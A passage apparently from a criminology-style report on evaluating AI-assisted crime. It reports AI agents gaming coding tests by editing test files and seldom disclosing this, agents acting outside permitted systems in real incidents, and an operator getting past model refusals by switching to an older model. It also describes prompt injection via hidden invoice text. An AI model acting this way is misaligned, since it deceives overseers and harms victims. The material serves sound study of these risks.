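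- Labour was cheap. The operator probably spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over about seven weeks.
- Attacks ran in parallel. In late August, one program did 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours, so about three scans were running at any time.
- Software did work that a gang would otherwise have divided among its members. One program searched for weaknesses, another broke in, and a third coordinated the campaign.

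With fewer accomplices, there are also fewer people who might inform the police or talk the offender out of the crime. The operator may still have needed others to turn the card numbers into money.

This case is weaker evidence that agents reduce the need for skill. The operator typed 1,951 prompts, only a few for each target, and many were as simple as "read the vulnerability report and start". But the operator used hackers' jargon in some prompts, and in one asked whether inserted code would stand out. The operator was probably experienced and used agents to do far more than one person could alone. The retest by Sperisen and colleagues is better evidence that a beginner could manage with agents, though its exercises had no defenders.

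Dividing 27 by 105 would not give a reliable success rate, because the operator had deleted 57 of the 105 projects, the count of companies is a minimum, and "compromised" covers anything from limited access to the theft of a customer database. Where Sela couldn't confirm a break-in independently, he relied on the agents' reports and logs, after checking that many of their other claims were accurate. He called the findings interim, and his employer sells protection against such attacks. The $25 in the headline is the average cost of a completed scan for weaknesses, so a successful break-in would have cost more.

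Anthropic's role as handler was limited. The operator switched to one of its older models after newer ones refused, and used other companies' models for the rest of the work.

Similar cases followed. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites from late September and broke into about 100 companies. The AI models cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, counting failed attempts. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes the theft of 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) adds that a single operator targeted 26 providers. That operator used two of the same programs as the operator in Gambit's case, and SOCRadar did not link the theft to a known group,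 so the two may be the same offender.

### How many people, how often and how well

AI could increase crime by leading more people to attempt it, leading each person to attempt it more often, or making each attempt more successful. A single "offender score" would not show which of these had changed.

| Quantity | Possible change in the invoice fraud | What a laboratory can measure |
|---|---|---|
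| How many people try | A former clerk who would never have attempted it now does | Very little |
| How often each person tries | A fraudster sends 100 invoices a month instead of 20 | Speed and persistence, but not how often offenders would choose to act |
| How well they do | More clerks pay, or pay larger sums | Success against the targets in the trial |

The three can move in opposite directions. If AI attracts many beginners to fraud, the average success rate may fall even though more firms lose money. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would conclude that AI had made fraudsters less dangerous.

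In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, starting from a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ransomware gangs at the third of RAND's levels and projects that AI increases the number that attack small companies but hardly changes the number that attack large ones. The projections are based on experts' judgements, and nobody has observed the change.

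Laboratory studies are best at measuring how well people perform. Researchers can also time participants, which gives an upper limit on how many attempts they could make. But a volunteer on a fixed fee lacks the reasons a real fraudster might have to stop, such as one large payment or a frightening call from the bank.

Trials mostly can't measure how many people would attempt a crime, because participants know that the exercise is legal, and their willingness to take part is almost no evidence of willingness to offend. They also don't face the choice of whether to cheat through an agent, which some people may find easier than cheating directly. The "onboarding" result suggests that a trial could measure persistence. Evaluators could let participants leave at any point with their full fee, then see whether those with AI keep going for longer after a failure. That would show whether AI makes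 people less likely to give up, but not whether they would have started.

Evaluators have to look outside the laboratory to count offenders, using account bans, arrests, criminal forums and surveys. They need this count and the number of attempts before they can estimate harm by multiplying attempts by success rates.

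## Testing AI agents that carry out the offence

A fraudster could have an AI agent run the whole invoice fraud, from choosing the supplier to answering the clerk's questions. An honest firm could tell its agent to bring in £20,000 by the end of the month, and the agent might bill customers for work that nobody did. The victims may lose the same amount in both cases, but only the first is AI misuse, because the firm didn't ask for a fraud.

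*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) makes a similar distinction for groups of AI agents that interact with one another. People build "maliciously aligned" agents for illegal purposes. In "unplanned emergent deviance", the agents' interactions cause harm that nobody intended, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

Some cases fall between misuse by the user and the agent's own behaviour. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the threat of ai crimes are under appreciated*, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money", after which the agent trades on inside information or sets up a pyramid scheme. The user never intended a crime, though some users might prefer not to ask how the agent made the money. Evaluators should publish the exact instruction with every result, since a small change of wording can turn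 a test of misuse into a test of the agent's own behaviour.

### What it means to call software an offender

Routine activity theory leaves motive aside, so it can describe a rule-breaking agent even if nobody has settled whether software wants anything. A password left on a public web page is valuable, visible and easy to use, whether a thief or a program finds it.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, argue on these grounds that theories about opportunities and controls should carry over to agents more easily than theories about emotions or social ties. They call the agents "deviant, not criminal", meaning that the agents broke a rule somebody had set. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, also avoid claiming that machines are offenders. They use theories of crime to decide what to measure.

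Calling an agent an "offender" is somewhat misleading, even as an analogy. Criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody can establish what an agent intended. An agent also loses nothing when someone catches it, while its developer and victims may lose a great deal. Worst of all, the word probably draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's task and permissions. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the agent no responsibility for preventing harm because it controls none of the conditions around it. The developer is responsible for retraining the agent.

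The analogy between AI agents and human offenders can also mislead a statistician, because a thousand copies of one model don't differ in their habits as much as a thousand burglars do. Running a model more times gives a better estimate for that model but is little help in predicting how the next model will behave.

### People who cheat through a machine

Experiments on delegation come closer than uplift trials to showing whether people would attempt a crime. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. Participants asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. By analogy, someone who would never write "invent some expenses" might be comfortable writing "get me the largest refund you can".

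Köbis and colleagues also found that machine agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a prohibition that named the specific task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. The evidence that vague instructions encourage cheating is therefore stronger than the evidence that delegating to a machine does. The difference in compliance between machines and humans still matters, because a human accomplice who refuses may end the plan.

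Cheating on an experimental task is very different from defrauding a firm, so evaluators can't use the results to estimate how many people are likely to commit fraud. They could still use the design by randomly giving some participants an agent that needs exact instructions and others an agent that accepts a general goal, then counting how many in each group choose a dishonest method.

### Forty simulated crimes

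Testing the agent itself requires a setting in which a crime can succeed or fail. An earlier benchmark, *PRISON* (2025), placed models in scripted crime scenarios and scored traits such as lying and manipulation. It found that models often proposed misleading statements without explicit instructions to do so, but its conversations lasted five turns and the crime could neither succeed nor fail.

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-based world in which one AI model plays a criminal with a small team. A second model estimates how likely each action is to work, and the software uses those probabilities to draw an outcome at random. A third model updates the world, including the guards and police, who can investigate, raise the alarm and make arrests. The 40 tasks include thefts, kidnappings and prison breaks in 11 settings, such as a hospital and a ship. Each attempt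 lasts up to 60 turns.

The researchers ran eight models from 2025 three times each on every task. They also counted attempts that used more force or caused more damage than the crime required (theft, for instance, requires neither).

| Model | Actions that did not fail | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts with unnecessary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 | 80% | 71% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 62% | 18% |
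| Qwen3-Max | 76% | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 43% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 35% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 14% | 5% |

General capability was a poor predictor of criminal success. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded more than four times as often. Success on individual actions was also a poor predictor. Across the eight models, its rank correlation with success on whole crimes was exactly zero, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

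The rules may be part of the explanation. The judging model can't mark a safe action, such as watching a guard or walking down a corridor, as a failure unless the action is impossible. A cautious model can therefore keep taking successful actions until it runs out of turns. Sonnet's low score may reflect reluctance to take the decisive step, though the published figures don't distinguish reluctance from inability. If Sonnet was reluctant, a user who found a way around that might make the model much more effective at committing the crime.

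Another weakness is that Doubao 1.6, which had the highest success rate of the eight models, also judged all the attempts behind those rates and ran the simulated world. Tang and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured their own models when rating individual actions, but no second judge rated success across all 40 tasks. Two people who read 25 complete attempts mostly approved of the judging.

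Five people tried the same tasks, with up to three attempting each one, and together they solved 19 of the 40. The aim was only to show that the tasks were possible. Even so, the three most successful models must each have solved more than 19 tasks at least once, because each succeeded in about 60% or more of its attempts. The five people were researchers, students and engineers, so the comparison is weak evidence of how models would compare with experienced criminals.

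Agents caused unnecessary harm in 133 of the 960 attempts, including 26 that involved lethal force or catastrophic destruction. Unnecessary harm had almost no correlation with how well a model carried out its actions. The two Claude models, for example, were about equally good at individual actions, but Haiku used excessive force or damage in 18% of attempts and Sonnet in 5%. This matters for estimates of misuse because a person who sends an agent to commit a theft may cause a worse crime than they intended.

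*VirtualCrime* assigns the model a criminal role, describes the exercise as a security simulation and states that nobody will carry out the actions. It therefore doesn't test whether a model would decide to commit a crime, and a model might refuse the same request in a real setting.

The simulation includes an offender, a target and guardians, which makes it unusually close to routine activity theory, but the published comparison mainly varies the offender. The obvious next experiment is to run the same models on the same building with no guards, inattentive guards and good guards. If good guards stopped every model equally well, the large differences in the table would matter much less.

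### Coding tasks that no agent can finish honestly

For an agent with a harmless goal, the usual concern is reward hacking, in which a system improves its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 short programming tasks that encourage this. Each came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification required the program to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but one test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

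The researchers told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file. They also told it that the task would count as accepted when every test passed. One test expected a wrong answer, so a program that correctly followed the specification had to fail it. The researchers recorded cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote its program to give that wrong answer.

The researchers gave each of five models every task six times, for a total of 600 episodes. In half of the episodes, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change to the files. The researchers also varied the pressure on the agent by mentioning earlier failures or threatening to shut it down. They registered their predictions and analysis before collecting the data, so they could not choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

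The odds of cheating with the notice were an estimated 0.60 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 1.02. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The p-value was 0.060, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing several hypotheses makes a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.093.

The models vary widely around this average. The last two rows below come from 240 episodes that the researchers added after the registered experiment, so those rows are exploratory, as are all comparisons within a single model.

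| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |

An average over these seven models has no clear meaning because nobody picked them as a sample of the agents in use. The notice might be well worth adding for a company that runs Kimi K3, but a company that runs Gemini 3.6 Flash would gain nothing from it.

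The notice is also a weak test of guardianship, because the auditor existed only as a sentence in the instructions. It is closer to the warning banners on decoy computers, which had mixed effects on human intruders. Detection came up in DeepSeek's written reasoning in 18% of the episodes where it cheated without the notice and 53% of those where it cheated with the notice, yet it cheated about as often either way. Ozer and Nti suggest building the guardian into the environment, for example with tests that the agent can't see, but they did not try this.

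The researchers got much better results with a different sentence, in which they told the agents to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict. In 280 further episodes with all seven models, no agent cheated. The five models that had cheated before had done so in 88% of the comparable episodes.

The sentence gave the agents a rule and also an honest way to finish, because it made reporting a conflict an acceptable outcome. In situational prevention, this counts as removing excuses, which is a poor defence against planned fraud. The sentence worked here because nobody wanted the agents to cheat, but a fraudster would leave it out.

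Asking a model about its intentions was a poor substitute for watching it work. GPT-5.6 rejected the dishonest option in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. The agents' own reports were not much more reliable. The three registered models that cheated clearly explained the conflict in only 27% of the episodes where they cheated. Kimi K3 usually admitted what it had done, but Gemini never explained it clearly, so evaluators should score cheating and disclosure separately.

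The tasks were small and had no victim. A program that gets one palindrome wrong does not resemble fraud, and an agent that cheats on a faulty test may still refuse to take someone's money.

### A monitored team chat

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can influence another. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave the same impossible tasks to 420 teams. Each team had three agents running on the same model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers wrote. In some teams the fourth member said it had cheated and that everyone did it. In others it said it had reported the problem honestly, and in the rest it said nothing.

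The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one. Most of the difference came from models that had not already settled on a solution. DeepSeek cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. GPT-5.6 had usually written the expected wrong answer into its program before the teammate spoke, and it never read the message.

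The researchers forbade the agents to discuss their tasks and told half of the teams that a human auditor read the chat. They predicted that mentioning the auditor would reduce forbidden messages, but 6.3% of the agents in those teams posted about their tasks, compared with 3.2% of the others. These percentages represent about 40 and 20 agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the predicted fall clearly did not occur.

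Most of the posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 addressed "the team lead". Ozer and colleagues think the agents may have treated the auditor as somebody to report to. If so, the monitoring encouraged useful reports that counted as violations in the experiment. Cheating was also slightly less common in the monitored teams, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. An evaluator who counted only forbidden messages would have concluded that the auditor made the agents behave worse.

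A teammate can also act as a guardian. When the fourth member admitted to cheating, the two Claude models told the user about it in 87% to 97% of their final reports. The other models did so in 20% or fewer.

### Eighteen real incidents

Lemieux and Abouzeid applied the theory's protective roles to 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, excluding cases in which a person directed the misuse. In several of the incidents, agents in training or under test reached outside computer systems without permission, and nobody had told them to attack those systems.

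In this reading, the developer is the handler because it can monitor and restrain the agent. Whoever controls the test environment, or a website the agent uses along the way, is a place manager. The owner of the outside system is a guardian. In the largest incident, all three failed. The developer was not monitoring the agents closely enough, the test environment allowed connections that it should have blocked, and the victim's security software detected the activity but did not classify it as urgent. In another incident, a volunteer software maintainer refused a harmful contribution, and no damage followed.

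This reading includes organisations that a report on the model alone would leave out, and it makes the remedies more specific. A developer can improve its monitoring, a testing company can check that its environment is really closed, and a website can make false accounts harder to open.

The evidence can't show that these failures caused the incidents. The collection includes only incidents that developers or other investigators noticed and chose to publish. It contains no comparable cases in which agents stayed within the rules, so nobody can tell whether weak monitoring was more common where agents broke them. Only one source, the UK AI Security Institute, gave a total number of attempts. It found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but said the test conditions were unlike those of public use.

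Sutton's objection also applies. Someone who already knows that an intrusion succeeded will easily find a guardian who looks incapable. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept much of this and claim only that the incidents have the structure the theory describes.

### A new criminology or an engineering problem

Campedelli thinks criminologists should study AI agents as participants in society, not only as tools, whether or not they are conscious. The argument is that agents act with little supervision, adapt to their surroundings and influence one another, so groups of them may cause harm that nobody could predict by testing them one at a time. The team-chat experiment gives this some support, since one message changed how often other agents cheated.

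Engineers already have simpler names for much of this behaviour, such as reward hacking, unclear instructions and faulty test software. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its task. On that view, a developer should repair the test environment and doesn't need a theory of crime. The priority sentence is good evidence for this view, because all five models that had cheated stopped once it made the instructions clear.

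However, faulty environments only partly explain the agents' harmful actions. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic later revised its account and concluded that the models had used biased reasoning to infer that they were in a simulation. When it recreated the incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs and an older one in about 80%, so two models can behave very differently in the same badly designed setting. The UK institute also found that some agents took unauthorised actions even when their instructions contained no mistake.

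Campedelli also doubts that theories about people will apply unchanged to machines. Machines learn differently and feel neither guilt nor empathy, and they may become less like people as developers train them on more machine-written text. This problem affects routine activity theory less than most theories because it assumes so little about the offender. For the same reason, it can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did.

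The engineering and criminological accounts lead to different remedies, and an evaluator can test both on the honest firm's billing agent. The evaluator would tell some copies of the agent, in one extra sentence, that missing the £20,000 target is acceptable. Separately, some of the imitation customers would check each invoice against the work they had ordered. If the extra sentence alone ended the false invoices, the firm could solve the problem by writing better instructions. If the agent kept sending them and only the customers' checks prevented losses, prevention would depend on the guardian, as it would have to with the fraudster's agent.

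## Choosing and measuring the target

The same false invoice might get £50,000 out of a building company and nothing out of a dentist. An evaluator who tries it on only one of them learns little about the fraud in general. Evaluators can learn more by first describing the possible targets, using measures that don't depend on whether the attack works, and then testing a range of them. Using independent measures also meets Sutton's objection.

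### Measures for a person, a network and a bank account

Felson and Clarke first used their four criteria to describe televisions and CDs. According to Ife and colleagues, value, visibility and access carry over to computers quite easily, while inertia is more contentious because data weighs nothing. One suggestion is to treat the size of the data as its inertia, since a thief with a slow connection may struggle to copy a huge database. The table below uses inertia more broadly to mean how hard a target is to move or exploit.

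| Criterion | Person | Company network | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Savings the person could send within a day | Price of the stolen records, or the cost of a day without the network | Money the offender could move and keep |
| Inertia | Score on a test of spotting scams | Share of servers with every security update | Daily transfer limit |
| Visibility | Personal facts that a ten-minute search turns up | Systems that a scan from the internet finds | Payees and payment dates that outsiders can learn |
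| Access | Ways a stranger can send the person a message | Login pages that need only a password | People and programs that can order a payment |

These twelve measures are proposals. The closest evidence comes from *Comparing victims of phishing and malware attacks* (Leukfeldt, 2015), which combined a Dutch survey with government records of people's income and savings. Of 9,163 internet users, 53 (0.6%) had lost money to phishing in the past year. Neither their wealth nor their software made a detectable difference to whether people lost money this way. But people were more likely to report malware (malicious software) if they used Windows, or if they downloaded files, played games or shopped online more often.

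The survey included only 53 phishing victims, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its answers date from 2011, and an AI agent that looks up each person first could make wealth matter more.

A company may be vulnerable through its administrative procedures as well as its servers. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) describes attackers who changed business records or approval arrangements so that the normal payment process sent the money. Other attackers in the same wave got in through unpatched or badly configured servers. An evaluator who counted only exposed servers would have missed the first method.

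### Clarke's CRAVED checklist

Clarke (1999) reviewed which products thieves steal most and found that these products tend to be concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (CRAVED). These traits overlap largely with the four criteria above. Removable goods have low inertia, available goods are visible and accessible, and enjoyment is one kind of value. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Know the products that are CRAVED by thieves* gives the example of burglars who prefer a DVD player to a microwave of the same price.

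The additions are "concealable" and "disposable", which mostly concern what happens after the theft. Batteries and disposable razors are among the items thieves take most from American drug stores, because they are easy to sell. Clarke thought ease of disposal might be the attribute that most determines how much of a product thieves steal.

It matters online too. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that a stolen bank password is far from enough to get money. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so the thief needs a money mule, a person who receives the transfer and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. The thief can use each mule for only one or two payments. The table therefore counts the money an offender could keep, which may be far less than the account balance.

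CRAVED describes goods, so it suits card numbers and customer records better than it suits people. A target's value also depends on the offender's purpose. In the 1980s, American joyriders took powerful cars such as the Chevrolet Camaro, while thieves who broke into cars for the contents preferred Volkswagens with good radios. Evaluators should therefore write the offender's profile before they rate the targets.

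### Flaws that nobody exploits

Researchers and companies report tens of thousands of new software vulnerabilities each year, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. An evaluator who counted every vulnerability as an attack would greatly overestimate how many are exploited. The total still matters, because if it doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers would exploit twice as many. They may also exploit some of the newest ones later.

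Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers who already have a working attack have little reason to build another, because turning a flaw into an attack takes a lot of effort up front. In data on two million attack signatures, they found that mass attackers tended to use one flaw per version of a program, chose easy ones and were slow to take up new ones. AI agents could weaken this pattern by making new attacks easier to build.

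### Sampling targets

Many hacking tests use machines that their designers made vulnerable on purpose. An agent that breaks into 12 of 20 such machines has a success rate of 60%. Its success rate on systems in use could be far lower, because many of them have no flaw that is similarly hard to exploit. If 5% of real servers had one, the agent would break into 3% of real servers.

To get a result that generalises, evaluators first have to decide which population they mean, such as British firms that pay suppliers by bank transfer. They can then divide it into groups that probably differ in suitability, choose firms at random within each group, and build imitations with the same settings. The groups also need weights. In this invented example, a fraudster's agent tries the same invoice on three kinds of firm:

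| Type of firm | Success in the test | Share of all firms | Share of real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Large | 2% | 5% | 30% |

The unweighted average of the three success rates is 17%. Weighting by the number of firms gives 31%, which is the chance of success against a firm picked at random. Weighting by where fraudsters send their invoices gives 14%. The 14% figure is the most useful for estimating current harm, but it will go out of date if AI leads fraudsters to choose different firms. Evaluators should publish the rate for each group so that others can change the weights.

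Repeating the attack a hundred times on one imitation firm gives a precise result for that firm only. Keeping a few firms aside until the end prevents anyone from adjusting the attack to suit them.

### Phishing experiments on people

An imitation firm can copy a real firm's software, but testing how people respond to a message requires real people. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and randomly divided them into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote them a personalized e-mail.

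| E-mail | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, which is enough to make the gap between spam and the rest convincing but too few for the 2-point gap to mean anything. The experts wrote a single e-mail for their whole group, about research jobs open to students of any subject. It might have done worse with a more varied audience.

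In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing e-mails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three e-mails, and 12 (11%) clicked a link (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 18%). Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but they only clicked, and nobody lost money or a password. No group received e-mails written by humans, so the study measures how often the deception worked, not the uplift from AI.

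In the two studies, the e-mails sent to students often referred to their own research, while one of those sent to the older volunteers offered a free coffee. The researchers also told the two groups different things beforehand. Because of these differences, the studies do not show that students are five times as gullible as pensioners.

Other experiments ask people what they think of a message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written phishing e-mails slightly less suspicious than harmless ones, on average. A second group, who saw phishing e-mails that real criminals had sent, could tell them from harmless ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked 180 people whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The participants knew that the messages were simulated, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do when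 they are busy.

Some frauds take much longer than one e-mail. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 22 people chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent. The participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app that stood in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of them, and the human partner persuaded 18%.

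The difference is large, but the trial was small and the two partners recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity. Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real victim who got bored could stop replying.

### Consent, debriefing and limits on harm

People who know that they are about to receive a phishing e-mail will look out for it, so most of these researchers didn't tell participants everything about the study. Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect targeted marketing e-mails and didn't mention that they would record clicks. Heiding and Lermen told participants that they were taking part in a behavioural study on e-mails. Ethics boards approved both studies. Everyone in the first study received a full explanation afterwards, and anyone who clicked in the second saw one immediately.

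Partial consent can bias the results in either direction. Heiding and Lermen thought their volunteers might have been unusually cautious, because they knew about the study and got several messages within days. But someone who has signed up to receive e-mails from a university may be more willing to open them.

The WhatsApp trial needed stronger protection because participants could become attached to their partners. The researchers screened people for severe distress before they joined, banned links and calls, and read the chats twice a day. Software also alerted them to words that suggested anxiety or self-harm. A moderate warning would have paused both chats and led to a phone call that day, and a serious one would have ended the person's participation. Neither kind of warning occurred. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the deception and let people delete their data. One participant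 wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", so a debriefing may itself be upsetting.

For the invoice fraud, evaluators could recruit bookkeepers for a study of office work and give them an imitation company's money to manage. The study wouldn't involve anyone's real passwords or employer. Evaluators should debrief all participants, including those who spotted the fraud, and offer to remove their data.

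These protections limit what a trial can find. Screening out people in distress is right, but romance scammers look for lonely people, so the results leave out some of those most at risk. Evaluators shouldn't try to fill that gap with a riskier experiment.

### When an attack pays

For a criminal who wants money, an attack is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success brings in £200, the expected gain is £2 per attempt. An attempt that costs £20 in labour then loses £18 on average, while one that costs £0.50 makes £1.50.

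Many technically possible attacks hardly ever happen because they would cost more than they earn. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of someone's dog. The guess may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the information is worth. An agent that can read a million social media pages cheaply might change that.

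Heiding and colleagues estimated the earnings and costs of the phishing e-mails in their trial. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks would lead to a payment, averaging $136. About 54% of people clicked, whether an expert or the AI wrote the e-mail, so each e-mail would bring in roughly $1.70 on average. The expert spent half an hour on each e-mail, which costs $2.74 even at the average Russian wage. Each AI-written e-mail cost 14 cents, which covers about a minute of human time and five cents in other costs.

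Building the tool would cost an estimated $16,120, so a fraudster would have to write to about 10,000 people to break even. The break-even number depends heavily on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, which Heiding and colleagues took from legitimate marketing. If that share were 0.6%, the fraudster would need to write to about 54,000 people. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so real profits would be lower.

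Lower costs can greatly increase the number of targets worth attacking. Imagine 1,000 large firms that would each lose £20,000 to a successful fraud, and 50,000 small clubs that would each lose £200. The success rate is 1% for both. At £20 an attempt, only the firms are worth attacking, and ten of them lose £200,000 in total. At £0.50, the clubs are worth attacking too, and 500 of them lose another £100,000. The amount stolen rises by only half, but the number of victims rises from 10 to 510, which an evaluator who reported only losses would miss.

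In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect something similar for software. Attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users because an attack on 10,000 people costs less to develop than one on 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Language models could find simple flaws in thousands of these obscure programs.

Language models could also help offenders find more to steal from each victim. Carlini and colleagues used one to search half a million e-mails from the energy company Enron, and it found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool. The models could also find evidence of an affair that a blackmailer might use. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, which was worthwhile if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

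*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) puts the AI cost of one complete run of a research prototype at about $0.70. If one victim in a hundred paid, a ransom of about $70 would cover the AI cost of all hundred attacks. The full cost would be higher, since attackers still have to get into the computers and collect the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise predicts that cheaper attacks will reach many organisations that were not previously worth an attacker's time.

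AI isn't always the cheapest labour, however. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports that insiders at romance-scam compounds, interviewed in late 2024 and 2025, said trafficked workers still cost less than AI models, though prices may have changed since. AI may also help gangs that used to attack small victims take on larger, better-defended ones. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls the extent of this shift "target uplift". A test should therefore include targets both larger and smaller than those the offender usually attacks.

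### Why some scammers want most people to ignore them

The effort a scam takes also helps explain why scam e-mails can be so unconvincing. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) notes that sending the first e-mail takes almost no money or effort, while each reply leads to hours of correspondence. Someone who replies but becomes suspicious a week later has wasted the scammer's time. A story about Nigerian millions puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay.

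Potential victims are harder to exploit when they are rarer. In one of Herley's calculations, reducing their share of the population from 10% to 1% cut the number of actual victims by a factor of almost 24. The scammer could no longer profit from pursuing doubtful prospects.

Scam compounds choose targets in much the same way. Workers ask about each target's job, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations. They drop those who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

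Cheap AI conversation could make this selection less important. In the next example, also invented, each victim pays £500:

| | Plausible e-mail | Implausible e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Profit at £20 per conversation | −£15,000 | £3,000 |
| Profit at £0.50 per conversation | £4,500 | £3,975 |

The implausible e-mail is the only profitable one when a person has to answer every reply, but when an agent does it for £0.50, the plausible e-mail is more profitable and reaches people who would have laughed at the implausible one. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest testing whether models can write deliberately suspicious messages that pick out the best victims. Evaluators could test both kinds of e-mail and record what each conversation costs, because counting only replies would make the plausible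 e-mail look better even when it loses money.

### AI agents as targets

A firm might replace its accounts clerk with an AI agent that reads invoices and pays them. The agent would also be a target, because it holds credentials such as a password or access key for the bank account. An attacker who could persuade the agent to use those credentials wouldn't need to steal them.

The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An invoice might contain a line in white text on a white background that tells the agent to send future payments to a new account. The agent might follow this instruction, which a clerk wouldn't see. Heiding and Lermen cite LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked AI e-mail assistants this way. The organisers tried several advanced defences, and attackers eventually got past them all. An attacker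 may also use an AI assistant to deceive its owner. In another case Heiding and Lermen cite, hidden text in an e-mail triggered a false security warning in Gmail.

The four criteria apply fairly easily to agents. An agent's value depends on what its credentials allow it to do, and a limit on each payment adds inertia. The agent is visible if outsiders can tell that software handles the invoices. Anyone who can send it text has access, so almost anyone has access to an agent that reads incoming e-mail.

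Agents may be easier than people to attack in large numbers. Herley calculated that if potential victims fell into 20 groups that each needed a different attack, the number of victims could drop by a factor of 17. Clerks differ in this way, but if thousands of firms used the same agent, an instruction that fooled one copy might fool most of them. A sample of targets should therefore include agents that run on different models, with different instructions and permissions.

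Testing AI agents is simpler than testing people, because nobody has to consent to the deception or recover from it. Evaluators can send thousands of invoices to an imitation firm's agent and let the attacker revise the text hidden in them after each failure. The defences in the contest held only for a time, so evaluators learn more from counting the attempts before the first wrong payment than from checking whether the first attempt worked.

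## Testing the guardians

A false invoice costs a firm nothing if somebody recognises it in time. The AI company has a chance to catch it as the handler, as do the firm's staff, software and payment rules as guardians, and the e-mail provider, the web host and the fraudster's bank as place managers.
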